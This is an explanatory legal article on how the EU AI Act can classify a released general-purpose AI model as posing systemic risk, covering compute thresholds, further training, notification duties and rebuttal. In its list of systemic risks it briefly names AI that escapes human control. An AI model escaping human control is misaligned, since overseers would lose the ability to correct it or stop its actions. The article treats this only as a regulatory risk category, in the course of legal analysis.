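# Designating general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk after their release under the EU AI Act

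## What does the AI Act mean by a model with systemic risk?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models inside chatbots, which other firms build into their own products. Everyone who supplies such a model in the EU must have a copyright policy and, with some exceptions for open-source models, document the model. Suppliers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a smaller class, must also test their models for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

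A company may release a model as an ordinary general-purpose model and learn months later that the law treats it as posing systemic risk. The company may have kept training the model until it met the legal test, or the model may have met the test from the start and the company never reported it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, may also decide that a model which falls short of the test matters as much as the models that meet it. In each case, the company has to deal with a model that customers already use and that other firms may have built into their products.

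### Which models, and whose

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not been released.

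The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no number, and "significant generality" could mean a lot or a little. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* ("the Guidelines"), published in July 2025, set a numerical threshold. The Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used as the standard measure of training computation) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on a large amount of data.

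The compute indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model even at 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow, while a model below the threshold exceptionally qualifies if it has the required generality. Only a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk, so a model that can only forecast weather or play chess is excluded, however much computation its developer uses.

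The duties fall on the provider, whether or not it is in Europe. The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the Commission considers the developer, rather than the repository's host, to be the provider.

"Placing on the market" means making the model available on the EU market for the first time. This includes offering it as a download, through a chatbot on a website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The Guidelines also count some internal use, where a company needs the model to provide a service to others or where its use affects people's rights in the EU. Because only the first time counts, a model has a single legal release date. That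 date is important because the Commission regards a provider's later training of a released model as a continuation of the same model, not as the creation of a new one.

### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the strongest models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms and users that build on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including cyberattacks, incidents involving nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, manipulation of people on a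 harmful scale, and AI that escapes human control.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission accepts in the Guidelines that this standard is relative, and expects it to rise as models improve.

A released model that stays unchanged does not enter the systemic-risk class as it ages, because the most advanced models pull further ahead of it. It can enter because of its capabilities only if its provider improves it, someone discovers that it was always more capable than believed, or the Commission changes the thresholds.

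Under the AI Act, systemic risk is inferred from a model's capabilities, or from an impact equivalent to them, so nobody has to prove that the model has caused harm or is about to. A provider can try to rebut the inference but has to supply the evidence.

### Two ways into the class

The test is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. A model counts as having systemic risk if it meets either of the two conditions in paragraph 1.

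Under point (a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). No official decision is required. In its Guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act to mean that the model is in the class, and its provider has the extra duties, from the moment the model meets this condition. The provider must also notify the Commission, but the model's status does not depend on the notification.

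Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The total covers several stages of training. This presumption avoids ranking every model against the frontier, which would be slow and open to dispute. The threshold is a hundred times the Guidelines' indicator for a general-purpose model, which is 10^23 FLOP. A text model with broad abilities that took 10^24 FLOP to train falls between the two, so its provider owes the ordinary duties and the presumption does not apply. If further training brings the total to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applies.

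The compute threshold creates only a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the whole of point (a) the "compute threshold condition", which is convenient but slightly misleading, because the legal question is what the model can do. If a model exceeds the threshold, its provider has the burden of showing that it is not among the most advanced. No presumption applies below the threshold, but on the wording of point (a), a model with frontier capabilities would still qualify even if it was trained with little compute.

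Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that thresholds should be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and the associated risk, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when improvements in algorithms or hardware make them outdated. It does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts under powers in the Act. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the 10^25 threshold as under review, but the July 2026 text still includes it.

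Point (b) applies only if the Commission decides that a model has capabilities *or an impact* equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Commission takes into account criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users and the model's access to tools. The words "or an impact" widen the class considerably, because a model of middling ability could qualify if it had an enormous user base. Point (b) could also cover a highly capable model whose training used too little computation to trigger the presumption. Until the Commission decides, a model that could qualify only under point (b) is an ordinary general-purpose model.

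The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on two grounds. A designation based on the Annex XIII criteria changes the model's status, and the provider's extra duties start then. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission and did not. In the Commission's reading, that model was already in the class because of its capabilities, so the extra duties started before the designation.

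### The duties

The table sets out the main duties from the European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

| Provision | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, for the authorities to request | All providers, except for qualifying open-source models |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give information to firms that build the model into their own systems | All providers, except for qualifying open-source models |
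| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | All providers |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Providers of models with systemic risk |
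| Article 55(1)(c) | Track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk |

The extra duties add to the ordinary ones. For open-source providers, the change is larger than the last four rows suggest, because the exception in the first two rows does not cover models with systemic risk. Open-source providers from outside the EU also lose their exemption from Article 54, which requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An open-source developer who owed little more than a copyright policy and a training summary can therefore become subject to all the duties.

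### Who enforces the rules, and since when

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, with national authorities in supporting roles. The AI Office does this work within the Commission, and the two are legally the same body because Article 3(47) makes every reference to the AI Office a reference to the Commission. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning that may lead to a designation.

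Four dates govern almost everything that follows from a model's classification.

- On 1 August 2024 the Act entered into force, though model providers did not yet have to do anything.
- On 2 August 2025 Chapter V began to apply. From that day providers owed the duties in the table and had to notify models with systemic risk, and the Commission could take decisions under Article 52, designations among them.
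- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- On 2 August 2027 the transition rule runs out. Under Article 111(3), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* reproduces, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until then to comply.

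For a year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The Commission's Guidelines state that these duties were still legally binding. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office used the year for "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which remain its preferred tool. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

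Under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V began to apply in 2025. The scientific panel's power to issue alerts is in Article 90, which belongs to Chapter IX and so falls under the general date of 2 August 2026. On that wording, the Commission could designate a model on its own initiative a year before the panel could formally prompt it to.

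*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk AI systems" to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. "High-risk" is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", but the high-risk rules are separate and cover systems in sensitive uses such as law enforcement or border control.

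### What the Guidelines can and cannot settle

The Guidelines, not the Act, set out the 10^23 indicator, treat later training as a continuation of the same model, and specify exactly when the extra duties begin. The Commission states in the Guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may also amend or withdraw the Guidelines.

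A provider would still be unwise to ignore the Guidelines, because the Commission designates models and imposes fines, and it will base its enforcement on the reading they set out. A provider that reads the Act differently may be right, but should expect the Commission to act on its own reading until the Court rules otherwise. The 10^25 presumption, however, is in Article 51 itself, so the Commission cannot change it by revising the Guidelines.

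## How can a model come to meet the test after its release?

A released model can enter the systemic-risk class in five ways. The provider may train it further until its total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Testers may find that it had frontier capabilities all along. The model may gain so many users that the Commission designates it, or the Commission may change the test. Another company may modify the model so heavily that the result is a new model with a new provider.

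### Further training by the provider

The Act does not define what distinguishes one model from another, so the Commission's Guidelines use the concept of a *lifecycle*. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main training run, which gives the model its general abilities using a large body of data. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose a broad concept because developers now compress models, merge them and train them on each other's outputs, which makes it hard to tell one model from another.

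A provider therefore cannot restart the count by giving an update a new name. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The Commission's concept also suggests that they are one model.

The Commission wants a provider to monitor its actual and expected computation throughout the model's lifecycle, even if the provider expects before pre-training to stay below 10^25 FLOP.

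As a general rule, the provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission applies this rule.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that the provider keeps private | Yes, including data it discards: if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count |
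| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights (learned parameters) the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke failures) | No |
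| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |

The rule on distillation leaves a large gap. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model that it never releases, then use that model's outputs to improve a smaller one already on the market. The smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate any private training data, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent.

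Providers may choose how to estimate the total. One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The other method estimates computation from the model's design. For many large language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

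### A worked example

Suppose a company pre-trains a text model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in the EU. The model is below the compute threshold, so the company treats it as an ordinary general-purpose model. A few months later, the company generates private synthetic data and uses it for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

| Stage | Computation (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
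|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, before release | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data generation, after release | 0.9 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, after release | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |

The reinforcement learning could take 2,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 35% of that peak for 2 million seconds, or about 23 days:

2,000 × 2,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

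At a steady pace, the total passes 10^25 floating-point operations on the nineteenth day, while customers are still using the old version. The Commission defines a model broadly enough that the old version and the one in training are the same model, so the presumption applies before the update is released. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Since it planned the run, it probably knew before the run started.

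The estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 is only 3% above the threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.34 × 10^25. With the same margin, the pre-training figure, estimated at 8.0 × 10^24, could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, so the model may already have been over the threshold when it was released. The margin includes the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

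The Commission tells providers to notify if their *estimated* value meets the threshold, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The company in the example must notify and cannot subtract 30% first. The company must also document its assumptions, which makes it harder to pick a convenient number.

An honest company could still reach a different answer by switching methods. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared hardware-based and design-based estimates for 23 training runs. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's margin. A company that gets 1.03 × 10^25 by one method could plausibly get 7.4 × 10^24 by the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and use their geometric mean, but the Commission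 lets them choose one method.

Whether the model meets the threshold also depends on how synthetic data is treated. If the company's synthetic data were publicly accessible, the 0.9 × 10^24 would not count and the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that developers can reuse for other models, whether or not it is public, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

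### Does training after release count at all?

The worked example assumes that computation after release counts toward the total. Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model and sets no cut-off date. However, according to the official wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

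If those last three words exclude training after the first release, the company in the example stops counting at 8.0 × 10^24, and the presumption would never apply to its model, however long the company kept training it. The Commission, however, asks providers to monitor the total "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", so on its reading training after release also counts.

The Commission probably has the better argument. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, and "includes" need not introduce a complete list. A provider also trains each update before deploying it, so the recital's wording can fit a model released in successive versions. A cut-off at first release would reward providers for releasing a model early and finishing its training afterwards. Still, a provider facing a fine could argue that the drafters chose the words "prior to deployment" deliberately,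 and no court has settled the question.

A cut-off would remove only the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities would still meet the test, but the Commission would have to establish them itself.

Heim and Koessler (2024) would prefer not to count post-training at all, whether it happens before or after release. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study, they accepted that Recital 111 covers fine-tuning but thought this a mistake. They argued that the known statistical relationships between computation and performance concern pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to measure it again each time. They also argued that fine-tuning adds too little computation to matter, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% in the cases they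 knew, apart from one small robotics model.

The argument from size is weaker than it was. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's computation on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues, including Heim. They say they probably would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. At that share, a model pre-trained with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold after post-training.

### Capabilities that come to light later

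A model can also meet the test without crossing the compute threshold, because Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once deployers start to work with it. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and testers later find a way of prompting it that brings its results level with the best models. It then has high-impact capabilities, and arguably had them from the start.

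Such a discovery is harder to act on than a compute total because it creates no presumption, so someone has to show that the model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission considers that, under the present rules, only the compute threshold and certain modifications by other companies trigger the duty to notify. On this reading, a provider could owe the extra duties because of a test result without having to submit a notification about it.

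In practice, it is often unclear whether a new technique reveals an ability or adds one. Either can take little computation. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B model on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. One of the training steps used pairs of better and worse answers to teach the model which kind people prefer. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the computation used to train the original model, and cite a rise in the aggregate benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

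Erben and colleagues also cite a gain much larger than three points. Fine-tuning a model with only 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, but its official total of training computation would hardly change.

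None of these cases shows a weak model catching up with the most capable ones. The larger gain was on a single benchmark, and Erben and colleagues note that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning across subjects that large models show. Late discoveries and improvements that take few resources are most likely to matter for a model that was already close to the most capable ones.

### Growing reach

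A model may become more important even if its capabilities stay the same. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Recital 111 suggests that a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has a significant impact on the EU market "due to its reach". On its own, this wording could mean that a model is automatically classified as presenting systemic risk once enough people use it.

Under Article 51, a model's reach can bring it into the systemic-risk class only through a Commission decision. A model whose customer base doubles in a month therefore keeps its ordinary status until the Commission designates it. The Commission could give reach a larger role in future, because a recital to the Act allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect.

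### A change to the test

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators. If it lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would cover the model in the worked example even without the later training. A new benchmark could have a similar effect on a model that performs well but took little computation to train. If the Commission raised the threshold, models between the old and new values would lose the presumption, though any that matched the most advanced models would stay in the class.

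It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues counter that society may adapt to capabilities that once seemed dangerous, and that regulators can examine only so many models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest it could also be tied to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run.

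Their study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. The Centre coordinated a pool of outside experts, who worked closely with the AI Office. Other studies in the collection propose ways to categorise models as general-purpose and to identify high-impact capabilities. The studies inform the Commission but do not represent its position.

The number of models above the current threshold supports the case for changing it. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The list dates from mid-2025, so it omits later large models and the true number must be higher. The list is also rough because, where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when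 Epoch AI checked them against known cases, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would sharply reduce the number of models covered at first. Of the 25 models on the 2025 list for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. But the higher threshold would soon cover about as many models as 10^25 did in 2025. Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

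The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so part of the test changes even if the Commission does nothing. If a provider takes a year after release to bring its model up to the level of today's most advanced models, the standard may have risen by then and the model may still not qualify on capabilities.

As the frontier advances, newer models can overtake an older model, but that model stays above the compute threshold because its cumulative training compute can never fall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023 and is far from it now. The Act still presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, even though it no longer does, and it is up to the provider to rebut the presumption.

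### Modification by another company

The lifecycle concept covers only what the provider does or has others do for it. If an independent company modifies a released model, the original model keeps its status, but the company may become the provider of a new model.

According to the Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

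If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed value. This value is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

When the original model has systemic risk and the modification is large enough, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too. The company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

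The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently reach the one-third mark. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that mark, which is more than the compute threshold itself. The preference training for Tülu 405B used about 1/25,000 of that amount.

The rule oddly treats the same work differently depending on who does it. If the provider of the model in the worked example adds 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total passes 10^25 and the presumption applies. If an independent company downloads the model and does the same work, it adds at most 29% of the original computation. That is less than a third, so the company would normally not become a provider, and nobody would have to notify the Commission of a model that is just as capable.

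The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change in capabilities was significant enough to make the company a provider. It could also stop using compute as the criterion. One of the Joint Research Centre's six studies sets out a framework for deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one, based on how much its behaviour has changed.

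## When must the provider notify the Commission, and can it argue against classification?

Under Article 52(1) of the Act (European Commission, *Article 52*, wording of 27 July 2026), the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities or after "it becomes known" that the model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments against classifying the model as posing systemic risk.

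### When the two weeks begin

Developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips well ahead, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* points out. The European Commission concludes in its Guidelines that a provider should estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify, possibly months before the model is finished. If the estimate is below, the two weeks begin when a new plan or a new count raises it above the threshold.

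For a released model, the notification period will usually start when the company approves further training. But if the company is still choosing between an update that would take the model to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and one that would take it only to 9 × 10^24, it does not yet know that the model will cross the threshold. In the Commission's view, a provider may have to notify once it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross, which is a lower standard than the Act's "known". A company leaning towards the larger update would therefore be wise to notify. Notifying does not classify the model as posing systemic risk, because that happens only when the model meets the test for classification.

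According to Recital 112, early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a model before it reaches the market and lets the provider start talking to the AI Office. Early notice matters most for open-source models, because a provider may find it harder to take the necessary measures after release and cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. A provider that notifies the Commission before publishing a larger update can discuss safeguards while it alone holds the new weights.

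The notification can be short. The Commission wants the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of the estimation method, including any approximations. A company that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk by modifying someone else's model has to send the same information. Rounding could cause confusion near the threshold. For example, 1.03 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly the threshold, but the presumption applies only above it. The provider can explain this in its description of the method. Providers file the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

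### A miscount discovered after release

Suppose a company estimates that its model took 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it without notifying anyone. Ten months later, an engineer notices that the estimate left out the compute used to generate synthetic training samples that the company then discarded. Generating them took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the true total was 1.05 × 10^25 on the day of release. Either the notification is already more than nine months late, or the company has two weeks from the engineer's discovery.

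On a literal reading of Article 52(1), a provider is late if it notifies the Commission more than two weeks after its model met the condition, even if nobody had noticed that the model met it. The words "becomes known" apply only to a condition that the model *will* meet.

*Recital 113*, part of the Act's preamble and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives some support to a more lenient reading. It allows the Commission to designate a model if its status had "not been known" or if its provider failed to notify. The drafters would hardly have needed to mention unknown cases separately if every unnoticed crossing were a failure to notify. They may, however, have been thinking of capabilities that are discovered late rather than of miscalculations.

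The Guidelines contain no rule for providers that miscount their compute in good faith. But the Commission tells providers to monitor their compute so that they can know when a model crosses the threshold, so a company that kept no count could hardly claim that it didn't know. The 30% tolerance for estimates does not clearly protect the company in the example either, although 1.05 × 10^25 is within 30% of 9.2 × 10^24. The tolerance allows for the difficulty of getting precise figures, such as chip utilisation (the share of their peak speed that the chips achieved), but the company left out a whole category of computation that the Commission expects providers to count. A company whose only mistake was a slightly wrong utilisation figure would have a better case.

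Whichever reading of "known" is right, the presumption has applied to the model since it crossed the threshold. The company's safest course is to notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering the crossing and state when it happened. The dispute would then matter mainly for whether the Commission could fine the company for notifying late.

### When tests, not compute, reveal the capabilities

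Long after release, a provider may also learn from new tests that a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. Whether the provider must then notify the Commission depends on how much of Article 51(1)(a) the notification duty covers.

The wording of Article 52(1) suggests that a provider must also notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities but falls below the compute threshold. Article 52(1) refers to the whole condition in Article 51(1)(a), that the model has high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(1)(a) mentions benchmarks but not compute. The European Commission adopts this reading in the short, legally non-binding summary it prints above the text of Article 52, where a provider must notify if its model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities".

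In two footnotes to the Guidelines, however, the European Commission takes the narrower view that, until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, only the compute threshold and certain large modifications trigger notification. Its General FAQ mentions only the compute threshold.

Two good arguments support the narrow view. Recital 112 links notification to "the requirements that lead to the presumption", and a test score does not currently lead to any presumption. A two-week deadline also needs a definite starting point. A compute total provides one, but a provider comparing its model with the most advanced models has to decide which benchmarks matter and how close the results must be.

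Article 52(2) also makes more sense on the narrow view, under which the requirement is to exceed 10^25 FLOP. It lets a provider argue against classification "although it meets that requirement", and the Commission accepts arguments that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A provider making that argument would contradict itself if the requirement were to have high-impact capabilities.

On the other hand, if the drafters had wanted only compute to trigger notification, they could have referred to Article 51(2), which contains the compute threshold, instead of Article 51(1)(a). The wide reading follows the wording of Article 52(1) more closely, while the narrow reading makes the procedure easier to operate. No court has decided which reading is correct.

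On the Commission's reading, the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify, even if testing after release shows that the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider must still meet the extra obligations for models with systemic risk, though the Commission may not know that the model is one. If the provider thinks the testers are wrong, it has no formal way to get a decision without notifying, because Article 52(2) lets it present arguments only "with its notification". It could notify voluntarily, since nothing in Article 52 forbids this.

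The European Commission accepts in a Q&A that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or "scaffolding". Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through longer tasks. Other people often build it, so the provider may not be the first to learn what its model can do.

The Commission could find out about a model's capabilities from published test results, from the scientific panel or by asking the provider. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, show that it expects providers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. A provider that has tested its model and found frontier capabilities would have trouble answering such requests without revealing the result.

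Once the Commission knows, it can designate the model, though its Guidelines leave some doubt about the legal basis. They describe designation under Article 52(1) as a response to a provider that broke its duty to notify, and on the Commission's own reading this provider had no such duty. But Article 52(1) itself requires only that the Commission has become aware of a model with systemic risks that it was not notified about, and Recital 113 covers models whose status nobody knew. The Commission could also avoid the problem by designating the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

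A delegated act that tied the presumption to a benchmark score would close the gap by giving the provider a clear event to report.

### Arguing that the model is an exception

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that, because of its specific characteristics, its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The provider must supply the evidence for this itself.

The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, for instance from the performance of smaller models. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on what the model can do:

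- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the number of training examples and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the tools it is likely to use and its context length, meaning how much text it can take in at once.

The provider of a released model can submit actual results instead of forecasts. But independent testers can run the same model, so the provider would be unwise to report only the benchmarks on which the model does badly.

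The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a company that crossed the threshold today with a model like GPT-4 would have a strong case against classification. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a stronger case with a model trained on 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one trained on 8 × 10^25.

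However, the Act allows these arguments only with the notification. Article 52(5) lets providers ask for reassessment, but only if the Commission designated the model on the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52 provides no express way to end the classification of a model that was included because of its compute, even if the model is far behind the frontier three years after notification.

A provider may instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still does not present systemic risks. The Commission gives no example of such an argument, and a good one is hard to think of. The provider cannot use the most obvious argument, that it has built or plans to build safeguards. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks despite safeguards, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them.

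A provider might answer that safety training changes the model's weights and is therefore one of the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission's position seems sounder, because a provider exempted on that ground would escape the duty to maintain the safeguards that justified the exemption. The case is less clear if the provider removed material on dangerous biology from the training data. The Commission asks about data selection as evidence of capabilities, so the filtering could help to show that the model never acquired a particular ability. It would not help much if the model matched the most advanced models in everything else.

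The Commission must hear the provider before rejecting its argument against classification. It sends the provider a draft of the decision and gives it access to the file, except for confidential material. The final decision must include reasons. Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines set a deadline for that decision.

The lack of a deadline matters because the extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has owed those duties since the model met the test. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the Guidelines do not cancel them for the earlier period. A provider may therefore have to run evaluations and report incidents for months before the Commission agrees that the model did not belong in the class.

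### How convincing must the argument be?

Article 52(2) requires the provider's arguments against classification to be "sufficiently substantiated". In the Guidelines, the Commission asks whether they are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52.

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on large online platforms, the Commission presumes that a company which exceeds certain size thresholds is a "gatekeeper" with special duties. The sentence that lets the company rebut this presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" closely resembles Article 52(2) of the AI Act. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried to rebut the presumption in 2023 and lost, first before the Commission and then before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. As Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket,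 Everyone Looks Small* recounts, the General Court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA to hold that a company must cast doubt on the presumption "with a high degree of plausibility".

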